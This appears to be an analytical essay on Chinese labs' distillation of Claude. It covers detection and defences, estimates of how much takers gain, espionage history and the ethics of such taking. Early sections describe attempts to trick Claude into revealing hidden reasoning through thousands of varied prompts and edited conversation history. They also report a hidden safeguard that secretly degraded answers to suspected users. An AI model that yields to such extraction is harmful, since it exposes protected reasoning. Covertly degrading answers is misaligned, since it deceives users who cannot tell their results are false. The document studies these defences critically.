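The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest finding the accounts by watching for new customers who use their full allowance immediately, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to an organisation and ban them together, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

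The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful as training data. Anthropic had already tried a similar method, and in June 2026 it apologised for a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that made answers worse when it flagged possible distillation. Researchers objected that the safeguard could spoil honest work, since someone testing the model could not tell that the results were false. Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three months later, the agencies recommended hidden changes without discussing what happens to customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

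Withholding the chain of thought is less deceptive. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic tested the effect by training one student model on Opus 4.8's full reasoning and another on summaries. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Summaries make distillation less effective, but a student that solves more than 70% of the problems is still useful. The article does not give the student's score before training, so it is hard to tell how much training on the summaries improved it.

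Distillers responded by trying to trick Claude into revealing the full text. One laboratory sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Distillers often altered the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", which checks that a customer has not changed anything before a piece of hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this check at first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where the company saw the most abuse. It applies to all accounts on the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account.

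### Did the defences work?

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that it had "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut leaves a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

The estimate also covers only part of the data that distillers can collect. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. A company could lose nearly all access to Claude's hidden reasoning and still collect millions of ordinary answers and summaries. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the defences would look more successful than they were if distillers found a method that was harder to detect. The announcement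 came six weeks after preserved thinking began, so distillers had had little time to adapt.

Even so, the figure deserves some weight. Anthropic designed these measures to block methods it had seen distillers use, and blocking them should cause a sharp drop. It also had a commercial reason to do less. According to 许's article, the company gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $15 million, although much of the traffic was probably text that customers sent, which costs less than answers.

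Some distillers will switch to other models. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker protection. A fall in distillation of Claude may therefore be partly offset by a rise in distillation of GPT or Gemini. The agencies' proposal that developers and cloud companies share information would help with this. It would help less when distillers buy conversations, because the buyer has no account to ban and the people whose conversations are sold may be ordinary users.

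### What ordinary users pay

Honest developers sometimes edit earlier parts of a conversation too. They shorten a long exchange to save money, insert reminders or give the model new tools halfway through. Under preserved thinking, a request with such edits now produces an error unless the developer rewrites the software or agrees to drop the hidden reasoning. Dropping it lets the conversation continue, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. A programmer who switches accounts mid-task also gets a slower and more expensive next answer. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's own apps do not have to change anything.

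Some customers also encounter the filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Because nearly all requests are legitimate, even a rate that low could mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. Suppose that distillers send 1,000 out of a million requests and the filter catches 900 of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would also block 999 legitimate requests, more than half of all those it blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that this filter blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive, so legitimate customers also pay when it blocks them by mistake.

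## How much the taker gains

The taker's gain from theft or distillation is the time or money it saved compared with reaching the same point unaided.

Suppose a company matches a rival's model four months after its release. The company gained three months if it would have needed seven without the rival model's answers, but only about two weeks if it would have needed four and a half. An outsider can observe the four months but has to estimate how long the company would have taken without those answers.

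### What else could explain the progress

A list of stolen items doesn't show how much the taker gained. Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages but gained almost nothing, because he never built a product with them. A single sentence about a failed experiment, however, could save a competitor millions of dollars. Stolen weights might save the taker only a few months, until a free model of similar ability appears.

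The taker may also have made progress for other reasons, most obviously by using published research. When OpenAI introduced a model in September 2024 that reasoned at length before answering, it kept the method secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that reasoning models and many other notable innovations came from OpenAI and Google, which have the most computing power. It describes replicating such innovations as one way for developers with fewer chips to keep up. These developers can also download open-weight models, study them and train them further.

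Chinese laboratories have skilled engineers of their own. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that they had pushed forward techniques for running models with less memory and computing power. One of his examples was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its weights in a compact four-bit format.

A developer's access to chips can distort estimates of how much it gained from distillation, in either direction. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "large and growing deficit" in China's computing power. A developer that falls behind for lack of chips may seem to have gained little from distillation, although it would have fallen further behind without it. One that smuggles in chips or rents them abroad may seem to have gained more from distillation than it did.

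### What a student learns from its teacher

Experiments can measure the gain more directly, because researchers can train two copies of one model and give only one of them the teacher's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed the models had picked up its confident style and little of its knowledge. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned small models and ordinary chat answers. Experiments with written reasoning have since produced very different results.

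In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters did far better when trained on about 800,000 examples DeepSeek had prepared with R1 than when trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the copy trained on the examples solved 72.6% of the problems, and the copy trained through reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

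In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam from 26.7% to 50%. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so they probably brought out skills the model already had from Alibaba's long and expensive training. A developer using this method therefore still has to build or find a strong model first.

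The most efficient kind of distillation uses the teacher model's token probabilities, which rivals mostly can't get. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes having a small student model write its own answers, then correcting them token by token using a larger model's probabilities. This raised the student's AIME score from 55.0% to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning raised the same student's score only to 67.6%, with about ten times as much computing time. Alibaba had the probabilities because it owned the larger model. A company distilling Claude normally has only the text Claude writes and the grades it gives, which contain far less information.

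These experiments show that distillation is a cheap way to spread a skill that somebody else developed. But they used small student models, so we cannot infer from them how many months distillation saves a company like Moonshot, whose own models are already close to the frontier.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. NSA, CISA and FBI analysts call the figure "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

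The amount of computing is plausible. Training takes about six calculations per token for every parameter the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.
- The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion seconds.
- Each chip therefore made about 340 trillion calculations a second.

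An H800 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at standard precision, and more at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the training. DeepSeek did not need a secret stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

Buying answers from a rival would have added little to DeepSeek's total cost. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions. Buying that many 2,000-token answers from GPT-4o at $10 per million tokens would have cost $30,000. Paying people $20 for each example would have cost $30 million, more than five times the cost of the training run. So the agencies have a point if "true cost" means the expense that a distiller avoids. But they have not shown that DeepSeek avoided it by copying American models, and DeepSeek says it produced these examples largely with its own models.

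The figure misleads mainly when people treat it as the whole cost of developing V3. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000, which also covers only computing time.

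### Critical core or useful shortcut?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work and say it significantly shortens development. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China agreed, writing in a joint November report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

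The companies kept coming back after Anthropic banned thousands of accounts, which supports this view, because they would have had little reason to take that trouble for data they could easily do without. A shortage of chips also makes the answers more valuable, since the American developer's computers produce them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argues that distillation also gives the taker a better starting point for developing later models, because AI systems do more and more of the research.

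In the *Interconnects* article, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, is nevertheless sceptical about the overall effect. In February 2026, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a "negligible impact" on its next model. He took the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would amount to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, while his team had used about 20 billion for the same stage of training. Even at 2,000 tokens each, they would exceed his team's total.

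Lambert's main objection is that developers now get much of a model's ability from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing, and no collection of Claude's answers can replace them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and expects its overall importance to keep falling. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers give a student a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

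DeepSeek's published work is the best evidence for the sceptics. To make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, its researchers gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct solutions, without showing it worked examples during this training. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model's earlier training data might have included some reasoning by other models, but DeepSeek also reported large gains with an Alibaba model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he could not be certain that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method did not depend on OpenAI's models.

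China's commerce ministry calls the agencies' allegations groundless and says that developers around the world use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The widespread use of distillation does not answer the claim about how much China gained, because a common technique can still help companies that are behind more than those that are ahead.

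Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 12 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, 80 times the number that Lambert had dismissed. But Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim that Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3, because he thinks Fable came out too late to matter. He is probably right about most of the training, since the models appeared only weeks apart, but a late batch of examples could still have improved particular skills.

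Distillation probably saves these companies months of work on some skills and a good deal of money on training examples. The phrase "critical core" still overstates its importance, because the answers they collect would be of little use to a company without a strong base model, chips and engineers who know how to run reinforcement learning.

### Did the gap close when the copying began?

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that campaigns for American leadership in technology, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper counts at least 44.8 million exchanges, through about 49,000 accounts, that Anthropic had attributed to four Chinese companies. It also compares the best American and Chinese models at six dates, using an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. The scores in the online version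 are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart.

The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5.

These dates fit poorly with the view that distillation closed the gap. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, so most of the 16 months in which the gap narrowed came earlier. The gap then tripled during 2025, while, according to the agencies, more companies were joining in. Almost two-thirds of the exchanges SCSP counted were Alibaba's, and those were in the spring of 2026, after the chart ends. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown even faster in 2025 without the campaigns. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese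 engineers with real advances.

### East Germany's industrial spies

Economists have had better data on East German espionage during the Cold War. The Stasi, the country's secret police, kept a database of what its informants in the West delivered, and much of it survived. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to track the information delivered from 1970 to 1989. They sorted the reports by industry and compared each industry's productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) in East and West Germany. If the spying worked, the East should have caught up faster in industries that had just received a lot of information.

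East Germany's industrial espionage narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information, a typical difference between a busy period and an average one, reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German industry was half as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 43% as productive without espionage. The results were similar when the economists used output per worker, a simpler measure, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

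Officials may have sent both spies and investment to the industries they favoured, which would make the estimated effect of the spying too large. The economists still found the effect after allowing for several other ways of acquiring technology, but they could not observe how the same industries would have done without the informants.

Most of East Germany's gain from spying came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, which is another reason not to judge a distillation campaign by its number of exchanges. The spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was not far behind. Chinese AI laboratories are not far behind either, so they should be able to use what they take. But stealing would save them less time than it saved East Germany. Western export controls cut East Germany off from much foreign technology, and it had few legal substitutes. A Chinese laboratory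 can download papers and whole models, so it would advance faster without stealing.

Glitz and Meyersson's research also suggested that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research and development, because the country had less reason to invent what it could steal. East Germany stayed well behind West Germany. Chinese AI companies show little sign so far of neglecting their own research, since they publish original methods that American developers can use.

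### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the time saved at one to two years.

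The saving was limited because the Soviet programme's main obstacles were a shortage of uranium and the need to build reactors to turn it into plutonium, rather than the bomb's design. Espionage also mattered less because some useful information was public. The US government published a long account of its project in August 1945, and Hiroshima had already proved that an atomic bomb worked. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which fits Holloway's estimate.

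Someone who steals a training recipe has a similar problem, because they still need the chips to use it. The comparison with the bomb fails for stolen weights, which are more like a finished bomb than a drawing of one, because a couple of servers may be enough to run them. The comparison is also a poor guide to how much the taker gains from distillation. At the pace of 2026, 18 months covers several generations of models, and nobody has shown that distillation saves close to that much time.

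### What the gap should do next

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind closed models, counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to match its score of 337 on an index of progress. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so comparing models on the day their weights came out is fairer. By that measure, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

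Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train their models for. Just Security gives an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Anyone predicting the gap should therefore choose the measure beforehand.

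If Anthropic's new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% or more, they could help test the rival views. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described further defences on 20 November, which may make it harder for distillers to switch from Claude to GPT. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to be a good test, because Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected in the summer. Models released from about the spring of 2027 would be a better test.

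| What to watch | If distillation is the core | If it is a useful shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at release | Rises well above four months and stays there | Rises by some weeks, then falls back |
| Companies affected | Nearly all those accused | Mainly independent laboratories |
| Skills affected | Most of them | Mainly new ones, for which the companies lack examples |
| Cost of development | Rises sharply | Rises somewhat, as companies buy or produce other data |

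The right-hand column is close to the forecast in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which predicts a "temporary setback" for some laboratories if they permanently lose access. Large technology companies would suffer less because they have plenty of data from their own products.

A wider gap could have other causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, but listed export controls and China's still-maturing chip industry as causes alongside the crackdown on distillation. American developers may also speed up. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if their models were as good as before.

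An unchanged gap would be just as hard to interpret, because distillers might have found other models to distill or bought conversations from resellers. American laboratories might also be keeping their best models private, which would make Raschka's method understate their lead.

Comparing individual developers would be more informative. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind the closed frontier. That is nearly three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot and is not among the companies accused of covert distillation. The difference may partly reflect what Moonshot took from Claude, or Moonshot may be better at building models. The agencies' case would be much stronger if Moonshot lost its lead over Amazon after the defences took effect, while Chinese developers that had never relied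 on distillation kept pace.

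## Whether such taking is wrong

How much a company gains from taking a rival's secrets does not determine whether it has wronged anyone. The law does not settle the question either, because a court can reject a fair complaint for lack of proof. People who call such taking theft may mean that it violates a property right, breaks a promise, takes unfair advantage of competitors, discourages invention or spreads dangerous abilities. These objections have different premises, so a reader can reject one and accept another.

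### Property earned by work

The best-known argument for owning what one has made comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who was thinking mainly of land. He argued that people own their labour, so someone who works on a thing that nobody owns gains a claim to it, as long as enough remains for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* applies this to a woman called Ginger, who spends weeks inventing a recipe for spicy noodles and keeps it in her head. Everyone else can still invent their own recipe or eat something else. Her control of the recipe leaves nobody worse off, so nobody has a good reason to deny it to her.

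Law & Liberty's *Why Intellectual Property Rights?* argues that creating value through productive work justifies owning ideas just as it justifies owning objects. On this view, a developer that has spent years and a lot of money on a model has a claim to its weights, and others remain free to train their own.

One reply is that copying does not use up knowledge, since the developer still has a working model. Critics of intellectual property conclude that if many people can use something at once, everybody should have access to it. The encyclopedia describes that premise as weak, because it would also give everybody access to a stranger's bank records and private thoughts. The reply still shows that the developer's loss is unusual. The developer loses control over the model and perhaps its lead, and how much that matters depends on what the taker does next.

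Another reply is that the developer did only part of the work. Every invention draws on knowledge built up by a whole society, so giving one inventor ownership would be like giving a dam to whoever laid the last brick. Defenders of property answer that this argument is too broad, since it would also deny a student credit for an essay. But the dam comparison fits AI especially well, because developers put other people's actual sentences into their training data, and some of those people have sued over it.

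### The developers' own copying

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup, who had also handled Waymo's suit against Uber, ruled in June 2025 that AI companies could train models on books they had lawfully bought but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic settled two months later, so no jury decided what it owed. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the main terms:

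- Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. That is four times the $750 that courts most often award.
- It destroys its pirated copies of those books.
- The copyright owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They can still sue over what its models write, and over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025.
- Anthropic states that it did not use the two pirate collections to train any language model it has released commercially.

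Some authors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or pay for licences, but the judge said the settlement could not provide that. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the payment as the largest ever in a copyright suit. It reports that many writers were unhappy because authors normally have to share the money equally with a publisher that still holds the rights, and because books without a timely US copyright registration earn nothing. Several appeals followed in August, mostly about lawyers' fees.

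If Anthropic's statement about its training data is true, people who say it built Claude from pirated books are wrong about the models it sells. But Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. It did not ask their authors, who earn no royalty on a used copy.

Many people therefore find the developers' complaints about distillation hypocritical. In *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies*, the columnist Collins (2026) wrote that China was doing to them what they had done to others. In July, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "double standards" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, The Straits Times, 2026). The ministry's point is weaker if those companies used open-weight models whose licences permit distillation, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does.

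A company that copied books may have no right to complain when somebody copies its model, which is one meaning of the charge of hypocrisy. But the company's copying does not excuse the distiller's.

A harder charge to answer is that the developers are inconsistent. They argue in court that a model learns from books without taking anything from the authors, and a distiller can say the same about training on Claude's answers. The developers can reply that a distiller agreed to terms, often lied about its identity, and is building a direct substitute for their product. An author might answer that nobody offered any terms, that downloading from a pirate library is no more honest than using a false name, and that distillers at least sometimes pay.

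People who think copying always requires consent will condemn both practices, while those who think anyone may learn from anything they can read will excuse both, apart from the piracy and the false accounts. Those who condemn only the distillers must believe that breaking an agreement or competing directly with the source makes a large moral difference.

### Promises and trust

One objection to taking research is that it breaks a promise. This objection applies even if nobody can own information, provided the promise was fair and freely given and somebody relied on it. An engineer who promises secrecy gets a salary and access to files that the employer would otherwise have locked away. Copying those files for a new venture abuses the employer's trust, even if the files prove worthless.

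Such taking is not always wrong. The legal scholar Deepa Varadarajan criticises trade-secret law for making no allowance for departing employees who use a secret to build a much better product or to reveal a danger to public health. Revealing a danger is easier to justify morally, because a promise to an employer can hardly oblige someone to let strangers come to harm. American law does protect people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence. Building a better product is a weaker excuse because the employee could have asked for permission, though an employer that wanted to bury the invention would refuse.

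A customer who clicks to accept terms of service makes a weaker promise, because few people read the terms and nobody can negotiate them, though an AI laboratory has lawyers who read them. A ban on using a model's answers to build a competing model also resembles the non-compete clauses that California refuses to enforce against employees. But an engineer who cannot work for a rival may lose a livelihood, while a laboratory that cannot use those answers can write its own training examples or use open-weight models.

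Using false accounts is harder to defend, because lying to a supplier is wrong on most views, even if the supplier's terms are unfair. Chinese laboratories might reply that they could not have bought the answers honestly, since Anthropic does not sell to companies in China. That excuse works only if Anthropic had no right to refuse them. People who think it unjust to exclude customers by nationality may give it some weight, but those who consider the refusal a reasonable security measure will not.

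Some distillers may also have betrayed their own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude. If they did, they exposed those customers' data to a foreign company, and Anthropic's own past conduct does not excuse that.

### Unfairness to competitors

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others paid for without contributing a share. The objection to free-riding assumes that the companies compete under common rules and that the taker keeps an advantage by breaking them. Anthropic makes this objection when it says distillers acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. It objects only to how rivals use distillation, not to distillation itself.

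The victims of free-riding include competitors who obey the rules. In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models, and accepted that this would slow their progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic in its reports nor the American agencies in their advisory accuse ByteDance of distillation. If the account is right, every Chinese competitor that distilled gained an advantage over ByteDance, which had refused to.

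A distiller can reply that the whole industry builds on other people's work. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Imitation also lowers prices for customers, and several of the accused companies publish their weights, which benefits everyone, including their American rivals. However, unlike Google, which chose to publish the transformer, Anthropic did not agree to help Moonshot.

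People also dispute whether the competition was fair to begin with. American export controls deny Chinese laboratories the best chips, so the laboratories may see distillation as making up for a handicap imposed by a foreign government. Supporters of the controls consider the handicap justified, and they think distillation is worse because it helps the laboratories overcome it.

### The incentive to invent

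One objection to such taking is that developers will spend less on research if rivals can quickly take the results. This objection concerns society's loss more than the developer's, and its strength depends on what the research costs, what it earns, and how long the developer alone has it. If a new training method costs $600 million to develop and earns an extra $100 million a month until a competitor has it too, the developer needs six months of exclusive use to recover the cost.

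- If a competitor needs seven months, the developer makes $100 million.
- If theft cuts that to five months, the developer loses $100 million, and would have done better not to start.
- If theft cuts the lead from twelve months to ten, the developer still makes $400 million.

The same two months of lost lead kill the project in one case and merely reduce the profit in the other.

The philosopher Adam Moore reaches a similar conclusion from self-interest alone, using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each copy the other or refrain. Each gets 3 points if both refrain and 2 if both copy. If only one copies, the copier gets 4 and the other gets 1. Copying earns an extra point whatever the other developer does, so two selfish developers both copy and get 2 points each instead of 3. A two-point penalty for copying would make refraining the better choice for both, so each has a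 reason to want a rule against copying.

Moore's argument works only if both sides have something worth copying. A developer far behind the leaders has little to lose if no rule forbids copying. Chinese laboratories had less reason to want such a rule in 2023 than they do now. If American companies do distill Chinese models, both sides would gain something from agreeing to stop.

Economists disagree about how much protection inventors need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that inventors get enough reward from being first, keeping secrets and selling related services. Their view is more reassuring about distillation than about stolen weights, because theft destroys the secrecy that provides part of that reward. Copying can also weaken the taker's incentive to invent, as it seems to have done in East Germany.

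Secrets also have a weaker claim to protection than patents do. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, which gives the public something in return, while a company can keep a trade secret for ever. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, defends trade-secret law in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, arguing that without it companies would spend more on locks and guards and share less with employees and partners.

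### Dangerous models and dangerous monopolies

The safety objection has three premises: that the model can help someone do serious harm, that its developer's safeguards make this less likely, and that whoever takes the model will remove or omit them. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and that foreign laboratories could pass the models' abilities to armies and surveillance agencies. It thinks the risk multiplies if the laboratories publish the weights.

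All three premises are plausible for a stolen frontier model, because whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing requests. They are less certain for distillation, because a laboratory that collects a model's answers about programming does not necessarily acquire knowledge of biology, and it can add its own safeguards.

This objection also applies to a company that builds an equally capable model itself and releases it without safeguards, because the danger is the same. Theft and distillation bring that danger sooner, and perhaps put dangerous models in the hands of people who could not have built them. Someone whose main concern is safety should therefore worry more about who can run a model than about how they got it, and should also ask the original developer why it built something so dangerous.

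Some people think it is more dangerous for one company or country to have the technology alone than for several to have it. A monopolist could dictate prices or military terms, and nobody could check what it did. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, said half a century later that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. China's commerce ministry speaks of "artificial intelligence hegemonism".

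Stealing a technology to break a monopoly gives it to whomever the thief chooses, which in Hall's case was Stalin. This does not usually distribute power more fairly. Publishing stolen weights would avoid favouring anyone, but it would spread the danger furthest. Someone concerned about both the monopoly and the missing safeguards therefore has little reason to approve of either kind of theft, and might prefer treaties, public oversight or shared access.

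A historical version of the same argument is that rich countries copied others to catch up and now want to stop poorer countries from doing the same. In the eighteenth century Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of an English spinning machine, and helped found the American cotton industry. The United States did not protect foreign authors' copyright until 1891, so American indignation about copying is fairly recent. The comparison is strongest for a poor country with no other way to catch up, and weaker for laboratories whose models are only months behind the best.

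### When a state may spy

Governments have an excuse for spying that companies lack, because they owe their citizens protection. Even so, Immanuel Kant called spying an "infernal art", according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Spying through a Glass Darkly*, a 2022 book by the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre. Fabre is more permissive, arguing that spying is justified, and sometimes a duty, but only to protect people's fundamental rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life.

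Fabre (2023), in *Reply to Critics*, applies this to economic espionage, which she defines as "the practice of acquiring secrets from private economic actors". In her example, a country, Blue, wages an unjust war on another, Green. One company supplies Blue's weapons and another its computer systems. Because Green is losing, she argues, its leaders may steal the companies' secrets, disrupt their business and use their research. She sees no difference in principle between taking commercial secrets and taking military ones. The spying must still be necessary, effective and proportionate to the harm it causes. Fabre rules out spying merely to give a country's companies a competitive advantage.

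Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, accepts her starting point but thinks she underestimates the harm to bystanders. A company that loses its advantage may lay off workers, who then spend less in local shops, so the harm spreads to people who threatened nobody. Spies can target a terrorist cell much more precisely. Bellaby therefore thinks economic espionage must bring a larger benefit to be proportionate. He also distinguishes between a government that steals secrets to inform itself and one that uses them to beat a competitor.

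He also argues that the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits foreseen but unintended harm, cannot excuse competitive espionage, because a rival's loss is the means to success and not a side effect. If Green uses stolen information to secure scarce oil that Blue's innocent citizens also need, it sacrifices them for its own benefit. Fabre largely concedes this, but replies that a state can use secrets purely to defend itself, and that she would reject economic espionage if it turned out to cause disproportionate harm.

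Suppose Green fears Blue's military AI. Green first needs good evidence of a wrongful threat, such as a plan to disable its hospitals with a new model. Blue's growing military strength is not enough, since Blue may be arming in self-defence. The argument is easiest to abuse here, because Washington and Beijing can each describe the other's lead as a threat. Green should also check whether it could learn enough from published research, open-weight models or an agreement on inspections.

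If the threat is real and nothing else would work, the next question is what Green takes and how it uses it.

- Reading Blue's test results to find out which attacks to expect is the easiest to justify. Blue's company loses some secrecy but can carry on as before.
- Copying the weights to test Green's own defences could also qualify. But Green would create a second copy for others to steal, so it would have to guard it well.
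- Using the weights to attack Blue first would need a justification for the attack itself, which a justification for spying does not supply.
- Giving the weights to a Green company so that it can win customers fails both philosophers' tests.

Some officials would defend even the last of these. Stansfield Turner, a former head of the CIA, asked why a country willing to steal military secrets should hesitate to steal economic ones, if its security depends on its economy. Fabre's principle could allow this in a few cases, because people's fundamental rights include a right to resources. A state facing a collapse of its food or power supply could appeal to it. A state that expects slower growth because a rival has better AI products could not, unless falling behind in AI would eventually leave it unable to feed or defend itself. Some people believe it would, and they disagree with others more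 about the future of AI than about ethics.

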